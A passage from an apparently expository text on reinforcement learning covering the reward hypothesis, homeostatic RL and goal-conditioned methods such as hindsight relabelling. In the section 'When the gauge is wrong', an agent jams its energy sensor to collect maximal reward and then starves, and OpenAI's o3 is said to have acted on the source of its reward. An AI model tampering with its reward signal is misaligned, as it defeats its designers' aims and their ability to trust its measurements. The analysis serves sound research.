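4. Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
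5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy their four axioms exactly when they rank gambles by the expected value of some utility function $u$. We can turn $u$ into a kind of reward by giving the agent, at each step, the change in utility that the step causes. Over a whole history, these changes add up to the history's utility. However, computing them may require remembering everything that has happened so far.

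The fifth axiom removes the need for that memory. Let the empty history have a utility of zero, and let $r(t)$ be the utility of a history that consists of the single step $t$. If we put $t$ in front of a history $h$ and in front of the empty history, the axiom gives

$$u(t \cdot h) - r(t) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(h) - 0\,], \quad \text{so} \quad u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The worth of a history is therefore the reward for its first step plus the discounted worth of the rest, as in the corridor. Here the discount may differ from step to step, so the formula covers both tasks that end and tasks that go on forever. Bowling and colleagues also proved the converse, that any preference a Markov reward captures satisfies all five axioms.

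The curator's goal violates the fifth axiom. Let $d$ be the worth of playing B in room 2 minus the worth of playing A there. If the robot played A in room 1, the curator wants B next, so $d$ times some nonnegative factor must be positive. If it played B, she wants A next, so $d$ times some nonnegative factor must be negative. Then $d$ would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. A preference violates the axiom in this way whenever an earlier event reverses which of two later outcomes is better.

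Abel and colleagues also gave a different counterexample, in which Alice insists on a particular action in a room that Bob never enters. No reward can distinguish two policies that differ only in that room. Bowling and colleagues don't count Alice's demand as a goal, because the two policies produce identical histories.

### A limit on reward or a gap in the state

These results can be read as a limit on what rewards can express. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate. Their main example concerns completeness. Some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice are not comparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. A reward function can't leave such a comparison open. Abel, Ho and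 Harutyunyan recommend that researchers stay open to other ways of describing goals.

The other reading is that the state contained too little information. Bowling and colleagues point out that a designer may observe more than the agent does, and the reward can depend on what she observes, including a record of past events. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, go further and propose deriving the state from the goal. Someone who only wants to walk to the park can treat all routes as equivalent, but someone who also wants coffee has to distinguish the routes that pass a café. The curator's goal likewise depends on which recording the robot played last, which a state containing only the room leaves out.

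The second reading fits the two-room task better, since remembering one recording is enough to solve it. Other tasks can require much more memory. For example, a sequence of twenty choices between two recordings has more than a million possible histories.

Extra memory also can't fix violations of the other axioms. Suppose a taxi company wants as many trips as possible, provided that it expects no more than one complaint a day. It prefers a cautious driving style, with 5 trips and no complaints, to a fast style with 10 trips and an average of 1.5 complaints, which breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the taxi runs at all. The fast style then averages 5 trips and 0.75 complaints, which is within the limit, while the cautious style averages only 2.5 trips. The company now prefers the fast style, and this reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues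 show that goals with such constraints can also violate continuity.

Some attitudes to risk also violate independence. Suppose a designer scores each gamble by its mean minus three times its variance. She prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0. Now suppose each option has a 50% chance of being replaced by 0. The certain 0 doesn't change, but the certain 1 becomes a gamble with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Its score is −0.25, so she now prefers the certain 0. Silver and his co-authors were right that a scalar reward can represent some forms of caution. For example, if a total of $x$ is worth $\sqrt{x}$ to the designer, an agent that keeps track of its total can receive the increase in $\sqrt{x}$ as its reward. But this method doesn't work for a penalty on variance.

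These examples count against the reward hypothesis if we accept their preferences as reasonable goals. Someone who thinks rationality requires following the axioms can reply that the taxi company's preferences are confused. The claim in *Reward is enough* is harder to test with such examples, because an agent might acquire language and perception by maximizing some reward even if no reward could express certain other goals.

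### What a reward number means

Abel and Ho compare goals to language, where the form of a sentence differs from its meaning. On their view, rewards are the form, and the preferences they stand for are the meaning. A reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. Doubling all the rewards in the museum doubles every value but doesn't change the ranking of the four policies, so the two reward functions mean the same thing.

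Whether other changes to the rewards preserve the goal depends on the task. Adding 1 to every reward in the museum raises all four values by 10 and leaves their ranking unchanged. In the corridor, the same change would reverse the goal, because walking straight to square 5 would have a return of about 4.2, while wandering forever without reaching it would have a return of 10.

The corridor bonus of 0.3 for each step to the right also changed the goal, because it made shuttling between two squares more rewarding than finishing. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues that describes a safe form for such bonuses. Each square gets a number called its potential, and the bonus for a step is the difference in potential between the two squares, adjusted for discounting. An agent that moves back then loses what it gained by moving forward, so it gains nothing by shuttling.

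Reward functions that reward different things can also lead to the same behaviour. A robot that earns rewards for playing A in room 1 and B in room 2 learns to play AB. A robot that earns rewards for changing recordings may also end up playing AB. To tell them apart, we can force each robot to play B in room 1 once. The robot that learned the fixed pairing will play B in room 2. The robot that learned to change recordings will play A, provided that its state includes the previous recording and its training covered what to do after B.

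## An agent that keeps an internal variable at its set point

The corridor agent earned reward for reaching a particular square, and the museum robot for playing a particular recording. An agent can also earn reward for the condition of its own body, such as its energy level or temperature. The desired level of such a variable is its set point. Homeostasis is the biologists' term for the process that keeps the variable near that level.

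In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull based a theory of motivation on homeostasis. According to his drive-reduction theory, a deviation from a set point creates a drive, and things are rewarding because they reduce that drive. Food is rewarding to a hungry rat because it makes the rat less hungry. The theory dominated research on motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but it didn't explain how an animal chooses its actions. A hungry rat has a reason to eat, but it still has to learn which way through a maze leads to food.

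Reinforcement learning has the opposite gap. It explains how an agent learns to get a reward, but someone has to supply the reward function. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011) combined reinforcement learning with homeostatic regulation. It calculated the reward from the reduction in drive and used a learning algorithm to find the actions that produce it. This approach is now known as homeostatic reinforcement learning.

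### The same food with different rewards

Suppose an agent has an energy level $H$ with a set point of 10. Its drive $D$ is the distance from the set point, and the reward for a step is the drive before it minus the drive after it:

$$D_t = |10 - H_t|, \qquad R_{t+1} = D_t - D_{t+1}.$$

A snack adds 3 to the agent's energy and a meal adds 6.

| Energy before eating | Drive before eating | Reward for a snack | Reward for a meal |
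|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | −3 | −6 |

When the agent's energy is 6, the meal gives less reward than the snack because it raises energy past the set point, to 12. When energy is 10, any food moves it further from the set point.

Since the same food gives different rewards at different energy levels, the policy's input must include the energy level. The museum robot's state had to include the previous recording for the same reason. The simplest approach is a table of every combination of internal and external states, but it grows quickly. A corridor of five squares and an energy level from 0 to 10 make 55 states, and adding a water level with the same range makes 605. Keramati and Gutkin concede that such a table soon becomes too large to learn in practice, so later work uses neural networks.

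An experimenter can find out what a trained agent pursues by changing its energy while keeping its surroundings the same. An agent that only seeks food would take the meal every time, while one that regulates its energy would choose the meal when its energy is 2, the snack at 6 and nothing at 10.

### Why maximizing reward minimizes deviation

The return is the discounted sum of these rewards:

$$G_0 = (D_0 - D_1) + \gamma (D_1 - D_2) + \gamma^2 (D_2 - D_3) + \cdots$$

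Every drive after the first appears twice. For example, $D_1$ appears once with a factor of −1 and once with a factor of γ, which together make −(1 − γ). Collecting the terms gives

$$G_0 = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\,(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \cdots).$$

Because the agent can't change its initial drive $D_0$, and 1 − γ is positive when γ is less than 1, the policy with the highest return is the one with the smallest discounted sum of later drives. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proved this for paths that end at the set point. The formula above also covers an agent that goes on forever, if its drive stays bounded.

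If γ is 1, the second term is zero and the rewards over $T$ steps add up to $D_0 - D_T$, so the total depends only on where the agent starts and ends. Suppose an agent starts with an energy of 4, and its energy changes only when it eats or runs. The table compares three plans that all end at the set point, using γ = 0.9 for the discounted return.

| Plan | Energy after each step | Discounted return | Undiscounted return |
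|---|---|---|---|
| eat a meal, then wait | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 6 | 6 |
| wait for three steps, then eat a meal | 4, 4, 4, 10 | 4.37 | 6 |
| run (−3), then eat three snacks | 1, 4, 7, 10 | 4.32 | 6 |

Without discounting, an agent has no reason to prefer eating now to bringing itself close to starvation first. With discounting, it eats at once.

The agent also can't profit by making itself hungry on purpose. If it runs at an energy of 10 and then eats a snack, it loses 3 from the run and gains 2.7 from the snack. Several earlier models set the reward to the size of the deficit times the amount eaten, with no penalty for becoming hungry. Under that reward, the snack would earn 0 at an energy of 10 but 9 after a run, so the agent would earn more by running first.

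Keramati and Gutkin suggest that their result explains why animals discount future rewards, since an animal that didn't would fail to keep its body stable. This explanation depends on defining reward as a change in drive. If an agent with a fixed lifespan instead received −D, the negative of its drive, as its reward at every step, it would keep its deviations small without discounting. The two rewards are closely related, because the change in drive equals a penalty of 1 − γ times the new drive plus a bonus of the kind that Ng and colleagues showed doesn't change which policy is best.

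If the agent dies and the episode ends early, it gets no more rewards, just as it would if its drive stayed constant forever. Dying while slightly hungry, with a drive of 1, is therefore no worse for its total reward than staying that hungry forever. A designer who wants the agent to survive has to make sure that it dies only when its drive is large, or add a separate penalty for death.

### Comparing the theory with animals

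Absolute distance is too simple a measure for animals. In the first table, a snack earned 3 whether the agent's energy was 2 or 6, but rats work harder for food when they are hungrier. Experimenters can measure this by raising the number of lever presses needed for each pellet until the rat gives up. Keramati and Gutkin use a more general drive,

$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m},$$

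where $h_i$ is the level of each internal variable and $h_i^*$ is its set point. If $n$ is greater than $m$ and both are greater than 1, larger portions earn more reward as long as they don't overshoot, and three further patterns appear. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive for a single need is the square of the deficit, which makes the patterns easy to check:

- Hunger makes food more rewarding. A snack earns 16 − 1 = 15 at an energy of 6, and 64 − 25 = 39 at an energy of 2.
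- Other needs make food less rewarding. At an energy of 7, a snack earns 9 if the agent isn't thirsty, but only about 2.4 if its water level is 4 below the set point.
- The agent avoids risk. At an energy of 6, a certain gain of 2 earns 12, while an even chance of gaining 4 or nothing earns 8 on average.

These patterns all have parallels in animal experiments. For instance, thirst suppresses behaviour aimed at food. But Keramati and Gutkin chose the exponents to produce these patterns, so the match only modestly supports the theory. Their prediction that a portion becomes less rewarding once it is large enough to overshoot the set point is a stronger test, because the models that multiply deficit by amount predict that larger portions are always more rewarding.

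Animals eat, drink and shiver in anticipation of a deficit, which was a well-known difficulty for Hull. In a 1980 experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, Mansfield and Cunningham presented rats with a distinctive cue each day before injecting them with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The rats' temperature fell sharply on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, evidently because they had learned to warm up in response to the cue.

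Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that could respond to such a cue by warming up or by doing nothing. Warming up moves the temperature away from its set point if no ethanol follows, but makes the later drop smaller if ethanol does follow. The simulated agents learned to warm up because this reduced the discounted sum of deviations over the following day. A thermostat that only reacts to the present temperature couldn't learn this.

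Another objection to Hull was that food delivered straight into a vein isn't rewarding, although it reduces hunger. In an experiment from 1969, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water either into the mouth or directly into the stomach. The animals that got water by mouth switched to the yellow key and pecked less once they had drunk enough. Those that got water in the stomach never switched to the yellow key.

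To account for this, Keramati and Gutkin separate what an outcome does to the body from what the animal senses. The reward depends on how much the water's taste and feel suggest it will reduce thirst. The body's water level depends on how much water is absorbed. Water sent straight to the stomach therefore quenches thirst without reinforcing the action that produced it. Simulated agents reproduced both results. When half of each portion went to the mouth and half to the stomach, they pecked more slowly but stopped at the same total amount.

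*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) discusses a 2022 study by Grove and colleagues that separated the effects of drinking a fluid from those of absorbing it. The study found that mice can learn to prefer a fluid because of how well it rehydrates them, and it identified a brain pathway that carries information about fluid balance to dopamine neurons. So the body's actual condition affects learning too, and the senses may provide a first estimate that later experience corrects.

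A change in hunger is like the devaluation test in the corridor. A planner can adjust at once, but an agent with only stored values has no way to determine which of them to change. Some psychologists think hunger strengthens all habits, including those for getting water. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the animal multiplies every stored value by the ratio of its new drive to its old one. If drive is the absolute distance from the set point, a fall in energy from 6 to 2 would double every value. This scaling gives the correct values only if every need has grown in the same proportion.

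Learning by trial and error is dangerous when some internal states are fatal. In another simulation, Keramati and Gutkin placed an agent 30 units from its set point and let it move one unit at a time, with no initial knowledge of which direction was better. Each step away from the set point was punished, so the agent became less likely to repeat it. Over a million steps, it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point. Keramati and Gutkin take this to show how animals could learn to avoid deadly states without ever visiting them. However, in a run of 100,000 agents, the largest deviation was 61, so at least one agent would have died if a deviation of 50 had been fatal.

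### A body that runs down

In the original theory, the internal state changes only when the agent acts, so an agent could eat until it reached the set point and then rest forever. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, gave their agent a body that changes continuously, so it has to keep looking after itself. They also moved the theory from discrete time steps to continuous time. The identity keeps its form, with $\ln \gamma$ in place of −(1 − γ) and an integral in place of the sum. For γ = 0.9, the two factors are almost equal, at −0.105 and −0.1.

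The simulated agent walks, runs and sleeps in a closed area with several resources at fixed places. Too much walking tires its muscles until it has to stop, and too little sleep eventually forces it to sleep. The agent has the drive function from the start but has to learn how its body and surroundings respond to its actions. One neural network learns to predict these changes, and another learns to estimate the discounted sum of future drives from any position and internal state. The agent usually chooses the action that the two networks predict will lead to the least deviation from the set point, but sometimes it chooses one at random.

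After training, the researchers varied the agent's internal state and mapped the deviation that the second network estimated at each point in the area. When the agent lacked a resource, the estimate was lowest near the place that supplied it, so the network had learned that different places meet different needs. These maps are more direct evidence of what the agent represents than its movements are, but they don't prove on their own that the agent always acts on the estimates.

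In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) ran a simpler version with two resources, with set points of 1 and 2. At first the agent wandered and its stores fell below zero. By 8,000 iterations it was approaching both set points, and by 14,000 it was walking directly between the two resources and its levels had more or less settled. About 30% of its actions were still exploratory. These simulations show that an agent can learn to regulate itself from scratch, but to learn, this agent had to go through a stage with its stores below zero, which is impossible for a real animal.

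### Agents with a stake in a partner's condition

If drives determine what an agent pursues, adding another agent's drive to its own should change how it behaves towards that agent. Yoshida and Man (2025) tested this in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, using a task based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to a Partner, which can't act. Each has an energy level that is either high or low. Without food, a high level drops to low with a probability of 0.1 per step. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

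The researchers compared four versions of the Possessor. The first had only its own drive and saw only its own energy. The second could also see the Partner's energy. In the third, the Possessor couldn't see the Partner's energy, but half of the Partner's drive counted towards its own:

$$D = D_{\text{Possessor}} + 0.5\, D_{\text{Partner}}.$$

The fourth version could see the Partner's energy and shared the Partner's drive. The first two versions seldom passed food, and their episodes stayed short. The third and fourth learned to keep both agents alive for long periods. The third passed food often and indiscriminately, while the fourth was better at passing it when the Partner was low on energy.

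A rough calculation shows why the coupling works. Yoshida and Man set the drive to about 0.05 when energy is high and 3 when it is low. If the Possessor is high and the Partner low, passing food reduces the coupled drive by about 1.47, half the difference between those two levels. It also carries a 10% risk that the Possessor's own energy drops, which adds about 0.29 to the drive on average. Without the coupling, passing food has only this second effect.

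The result for the second version is more informative, since its Possessor had the information it needed to help but no reward for doing so. The episode ends if the Partner runs out of energy, but because the reward is based on changes in drive, a well-fed Possessor loses no reward by letting that happen.

Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in a corridor where the Possessor had to carry the food to its Partner, and in an open field where either agent could have an accident and need feeding before it could move again. They also tested agents that couldn't read each other's energy directly. Each agent displayed five numbers that depended on its energy, like a facial expression. The Possessor learned to decode its own energy from its expression, then applied the same decoder to the Partner's expression. In the corridor, episodes lasted about 2,100 to 2,800 steps on average with the coupling,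 compared with about 350 when the Possessor only saw the Partner's expression or the decoded energy. To the researchers' surprise, a random, untrained decoder also extended episodes to 1,100 to 1,600 steps, so accurate decoding explains only part of the improvement.

Yoshida and Man call these mechanisms "empathy", but the experiments establish less than that word implies. The designers put the Partner's drive into the Possessor's reward, so the Possessor learned only how to reduce that drive.

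### Choosing set points and weighing needs

Yoshida and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning lets the designer choose the rewards, whereas homeostatic reinforcement learning derives them from the body's needs. This is an advantage in explaining animals, because evolution can account for their set points. In the simulations above, however, people still decided what the agent would pursue by choosing the set points and the drive function.

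If the can-collecting robot's only set point were a full battery, it would do best to sit in its dock forever. To get any cans collected, the designer would have to add a need for cans, perhaps with a set point of fifty a day. Juechems and Summerfield have suggested that people similarly set themselves financial targets that act as set points. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards with a corresponding regulatory system, and leave novelty and social rewards as open problems. A monkey working on a puzzle for its own sake has no obvious variable to bring back to a set point.

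An agent with several needs also requires a common scale for them. If we measure water in millilitres instead of litres, every water deficit becomes a thousand times larger, and an agent that compares absolute distances from its set points will neglect food to correct a slight thirst. In *An Adaptive Robot Motivational System*, Konidaris and Barto (2006) kept the levels of a robot's drives comparable and let their priorities adapt during its lifetime. Laurencon and colleagues describe a system in which each drive level runs from 0 for total dissatisfaction to 1 for full satisfaction, and resources that are hard to reach get more weight.

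Laurencon and colleagues left out such priorities, partly because they make the theory harder to analyse. Their agent learns where each resource is and can plan around scarcity without any extra weight. But treating all deviations equally is also a choice of weights, and learning can't correct it, because the agent has no other standard for judging its needs. Another option is to give each need its own learner and let the learners compete over the next action. Yoshida and colleagues report that Dulberg and colleagues found this more efficient than a single learner in complex environments. It still requires a rule for comparing an urgent thirst with a moderate hunger.

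### When the gauge is wrong

An agent can measure its energy only through a sensor, and its reward depends on the reading. Keramati and Gutkin note that maximizing reward keeps the body stable only if the agent's estimates of how food affects the body are right on average. They attribute animals' liking for saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no calories, to an overestimate of its effect on the body.

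They also modelled overeating by adding a fixed bonus $T$ to the reward for especially tasty food. With a squared drive and portions of size $K$, the agent behaves exactly as if its set point were $T/2K$ higher. If $K = 3$ and $T = 12$, the shift is 2, so the agent regulates its energy around 12 instead of 10. A gauge that reads 2 too low would produce the same behaviour, so an observer who saw only the behaviour couldn't tell whether the cause was a wrong set point, a faulty gauge or the bonus for tasty food.

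The problem is worse if the agent can alter the gauge. Suppose the agent has an energy of 2 and can jam the gauge so that it always reads 10. The measured drive falls from 8 to 0, which earns a reward of 8, compared with 6 for the meal. The identity implies that no policy can earn a return higher than the initial drive, so jamming the gauge is optimal. After that, eating earns no reward because the reading no longer changes, so the agent has no incentive to eat and starves.

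The identity still holds here, but for the measured drive instead of the real one. One precaution is to keep the gauge out of the agent's reach. Another is to use a planner that predicts its actual energy and applies the drive function to that prediction, since jamming the gauge would leave the predicted energy at 2. But the planner has to learn about its energy from some sensor, so it needs at least one that it can't tamper with. None of the simulated agents described above could tamper with its own readings, so these experiments don't show whether an agent would learn to do so if it could. OpenAI's o3, discussed later, could act on the source of its reward.

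## A robot arm given its target as an input

The corridor agent learned to reach square 5, and the homeostatic agent learned to keep its energy at 10. Both targets were part of the reward function, so a designer who wanted a different target would have to change the reward and retrain the agent. That would be impractical for a robot arm that has to put boxes wherever its operator wants them. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning avoids the retraining by making the target one of the agent's inputs.

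### One policy for many targets

A goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, chooses an action from the state $s$ and the target $g$, which usually stays the same for a whole episode. The value function $V(s,g)$ gives the return to expect from state $s$ when the target is $g$. Suppose any square of the corridor can be the target, and reaching it earns 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the best possible values are

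$$V_*(s,g) = 0.9^{\,|s-g|-1} \quad \text{for } s \neq g.$$

Square 3 has a value of 0.9 whether the target is square 5 or square 1, but the agent should go right to reach square 5 and left to reach square 1.

The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the idea from Leslie Kaelbling's work in 1993 to a 2011 system called Horde, which kept a separate value function for each target and updated all of them from the same experience. In *Universal Value Function Approximators* (2015), Schaul, Horgan and colleagues replaced these separate functions with a single function of state and target. Their method turns the state and the target into separate lists of numbers and estimates the value from both lists. It can therefore estimate values for targets absent from training.

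The usual reward depends only on whether the agent has reached the target. For a box on a table, it might be 0 when the box is within a few centimetres of the target and −1 at every other step. The target needn't describe the whole state. The operator can specify where the box should be without specifying the arm's joint angles. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) defines a goal as a description the agent can receive as input, a reward function, and a continuation function, which sets the timescale for reaching the goal.

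In the earlier devaluation test, the Q-learning agent made eight unrewarded trips before it stopped going to square 5. A well-trained goal-conditioned agent turns round as soon as its input changes from 5 to 1. But it still has no model of the corridor, so it can adjust to a new wall only by bumping into it.

### Storing a miss as a hit

Rewards become very sparse when the target is a precise position. In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) point out that with random movement in $n$ dimensions, the chance of landing within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a given target is proportional to $\varepsilon^n$. In three dimensions, halving $\varepsilon$ makes a hit eight times less likely. Ordinary goal-conditioned Q-learning learned nothing in a test environment with six dimensions.

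Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, found a way to learn from the misses. They compared it to practising a shot in hockey. A puck that passes to the right of the net would have gone in if the net had stood further to the right, so the shot shows how to hit that other position. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It draws a starting state and a target, and the agent acts for one episode, with some randomness for exploration.
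2. It stores every step of the episode along with the target and the reward. If the agent missed, every stored reward is −1.
3. It picks a state that the agent did reach, such as the last one, and stores the steps again as if that state had been the target, with the rewards recalculated.
4. It trains the agent on a random sample of stored steps, which includes both versions.

Relabelling works because the target affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose. Q-learning can do this, but basic REINFORCE can't. The designer also has to supply a rule for determining which target a given state satisfies.

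Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried the method on strings of bits. The agent sees a string and a target string, and flips one bit per step. They gave the agent a reward of −1 for every step until the strings matched. The example below instead gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, as in the corridor, which favours the same behaviour if the episode ends at a match.

In a three-bit example, the start is 000 and the target is 110. The agent may make three flips, and it happens to flip bit 3, then bit 1, then bit 2.

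| String before | Flip | String after | Reward if the target is 110 | Reward if the target is 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | bit 3 | 001 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | bit 1 | 101 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | bit 2 | 111 | 0 | 1 |

If all values start at zero, the agent learns nothing from the steps stored with the original target. The relabelled copy raises the value of flipping bit 2 in 101 when the target is 111, and further replays pass some of that value back to the earlier flips, as in the corridor.

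A table would store this knowledge separately from its entries for 110. A neural network receives the string and the target together, and in the rewarded step the agent flipped the one bit that differed between them. After many such examples with different targets, the network can learn the general pattern of flipping a bit that differs from the target, which also lets the agent reach 110.

An agent that flips bits at random will often reach a three-bit target, so relabelling isn't essential for targets that short. But an episode of $n$ flips visits at most $n+1$ of the $2^n$ possible strings, so the chance of reaching a random target is at most 1 in 585 for 13 bits and about 1 in 27 billion for 40 bits. In the experiments, Q-learning with a neural network solved the task up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it. There are about 10¹⁵ strings of 50 bits, so the agent had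 never reached almost all of its test targets before.

### Pushing, sliding and lifting

The main experiments used a simulated arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. In the pushing task, the arm had its fingers locked and had to move a box to a target on the table. In the sliding task, the target was out of reach, so the arm had to hit a puck hard enough for it to stop in the right place. In pick-and-place, the arm had to grip the box and lift it to a target in the air. An attempt succeeded if the object ended up within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding.

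An actor–critic method without relabelling solved none of the tasks. Adding a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar positions produced some progress, but only on sliding. With relabelling, the same method solved all three tasks almost perfectly. For sliding, this required the best way of choosing substitute targets, which was to pick four or eight states that the agent reached later in the same episode. To help with pick-and-place, Andrychowicz and colleagues began half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper, but they later found this unnecessary if some of the targets lay on the table.

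Relabelling helped even when the operator only cared about one target, and training was faster with many targets than with one. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe the effect as an implicit curriculum. At first the agent reaches only places it can get to by moving randomly, and those become its practice targets. As its skill improves, it reaches harder places, which then become targets too.

They also tried rewards for bringing the object closer to the target, which seem more informative than a hit or miss. None of these rewards worked, with or without relabelling. One likely reason is that they punished the arm for moving the box the wrong way before it had learned to control the box, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

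When the researchers transferred the pick-and-place policy to a physical robot, it failed in three of five trials because of small errors in locating the box. After they retrained it with random errors of about 1 cm added to the observations, it succeeded in all five. Five trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the skill could transfer.

### When relabelling mistakes luck for skill

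Blier and Ollivier proved that relabelling introduces no bias if nothing in the environment is random and every target is reachable. They also constructed a case in which it fails badly, where an agent on a grid of 100 squares has an extra action that sends it to a random square and freezes it there. This action reaches any particular target only 1% of the time, but relabelling always stores the jump as a successful way of getting to the square where the agent landed.

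Suppose the algorithm stores each jump five times, once with the original target and four times with the square where the agent landed as the target. For any given target, a fifth of the stored jumps are originals, which succeed 1% of the time, and four fifths are relabelled copies, which always succeed. The apparent success rate is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8, or about 80%, rather than the true 1%. In Blier and Ollivier's experiment, the agent learned to choose the freezing action every time.

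*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) describes this as survivorship bias and reports it in more realistic tasks. A simulated car trained with relabelling learned to run a red light. A robot on a grid preferred a short path through a square that had a 75% chance of disabling it. If a robot that gets past this square always reaches the target, the relabelled data for that target contain only the quarter of attempts in which the robot survived.

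Their correction gives lucky outcomes less weight the more over-represented they are, and here they are over-represented by a factor of four. The relabelled data for that target contain no failures to reweight, so the method also pairs stored steps with randomly drawn targets. In a task where an arm throws a ball and wind may blow it off course, the correction raised the success rate from 55% to 75%. On a physical wheeled robot whose shortcut was sometimes blocked, it raised the number of successes from four to six out of ten. The correction needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update.

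### Learning without a reward function

Relabelling still uses a designer's rule for when a state counts as reaching the target. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) removed that rule from training in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. Given a state and action, their critic learns to distinguish a state that came later in the same episode from one drawn at random from all the agent's experience. The order of events provides the answers, so the training data need no labels or rewards. Researchers call this self-supervised learning.

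A critic that does this perfectly gives each pair a score of

$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}.$$

Here $p(g \mid s,a)$ is the probability of finding the agent at $g$ at a random later step, where each step is γ times as likely to be picked as the one before. The denominator is how often $g$ turns up in general. If $p(g \mid s,a)$ is 20% for going left and 5% for going right, and the target makes up 2% of all states, then left scores log 10, or 2.3, and right scores log 2.5, or 0.9, so the policy learns to go left. If the target were ten times rarer, both scores would rise by the same amount and left would still score higher.

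Eysenbach and colleagues proved that, apart from the constant $p(g)$, the exponential of this score equals an action value. The implied reward at each step is proportional to the probability of being at the target one step later, so the designer does not have to choose a distance or tolerance for training. The formula also does not give the freezing action undue credit. If the agent's experience covers all 100 squares evenly, a random jump makes the target no more likely than usual, so the jump's score is log 1 = 0.

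The critic pools the agent's behaviour under all its targets, so its estimate doesn't exactly match what the agent would achieve when aiming at $g$. A proof that the policy improves requires discarding some of the data, but Eysenbach and colleagues kept all of it because discarding some made performance worse. Their method beat a version of hindsight relabelling on most of the simulated tasks. On the hardest one, moving an object from one bin to another, it was the only method to succeed. With camera images as input, its success rate on that task stayed below 50%, while the other methods made no progress.

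### What very deep networks added

Networks in reinforcement learning usually have two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*. They measured how many of an episode's 1,000 steps the agent spent near its target. The table gives some of the averages.

| Simulated task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
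|---|---|---|
| Arm pushing an object, easy version | 308 | 762 |
| Arm picking objects from a bin | 38 | 219 |
| Four-legged robot in a winding maze | 11 | 286 |
| Humanoid without a maze | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a large maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The last row is an improvement of about a thousandfold, but the humanoid still spent only 6% of its time near the target.

Performance often jumped when the network reached a certain depth, and the agent's behaviour changed too. The humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target with 4 layers, but walked there upright with 16. In a U-shaped maze, agents with 256 layers learned to vault over the wall or to sit on it and wriggle across.

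Wang and colleagues also mapped the critic's values in a maze where the four-legged robot first has to move away from the target. The 4-layer critic gave high values to places close to the target in a straight line, even with a wall in between. The 64-layer critic's values followed the route around the wall. Without a wall, both patterns would produce much the same behaviour.

Deeper networks also did better on targets farther away than any in their training. In one experiment, agents trained only on targets within 3 units of the start and were then tested on targets up to 6 units away. The 4-layer agents reached only the nearest test target, while the 64-layer agents sometimes reached the farthest.

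Part of the improvement came from better exploration. The researchers trained a deep and a shallow network on the same data, which a third network had collected. The deep network did much better than the shallow one when the collector was also deep, but both did poorly when the collector was shallow, because its data covered too little of the environment.

This also limits where depth is useful. With a fixed data set and no further exploration, going from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance in two of three environments. Methods based on temporal-difference learning gained nothing from more than 4 layers. One of them, SAC, at first learned faster than the 64-layer contrastive agents in two humanoid mazes, and they later matched it but did not surpass it. Deeper networks also take longer to train. In the U-shaped maze, training took about 3 hours with 4 layers and 134 hours with 1,024.

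### Choosing the target and the measure

Even in self-supervised training, the designer decides which features of a state a target describes. Amir and colleagues propose deriving states from goals. In their theory, an agent's states, which they call telic states, are groups of possible experiences that are equivalent with respect to its goal. They draw on the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that we group things under one concept because they serve the same purpose. Different objects count as cups, for example, because we can drink from them.

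The robot arm has a simple, hand-made version of this. Its targets specify only the box's position, so every arrangement of the joints counts as the same outcome if the box is in the same place. The arm still needs its joint angles and the gripper's position to act, so the goal alone can't determine what an agent represents. Amir and colleagues simplify this part of the problem by assuming that the agent already has a model of its environment.

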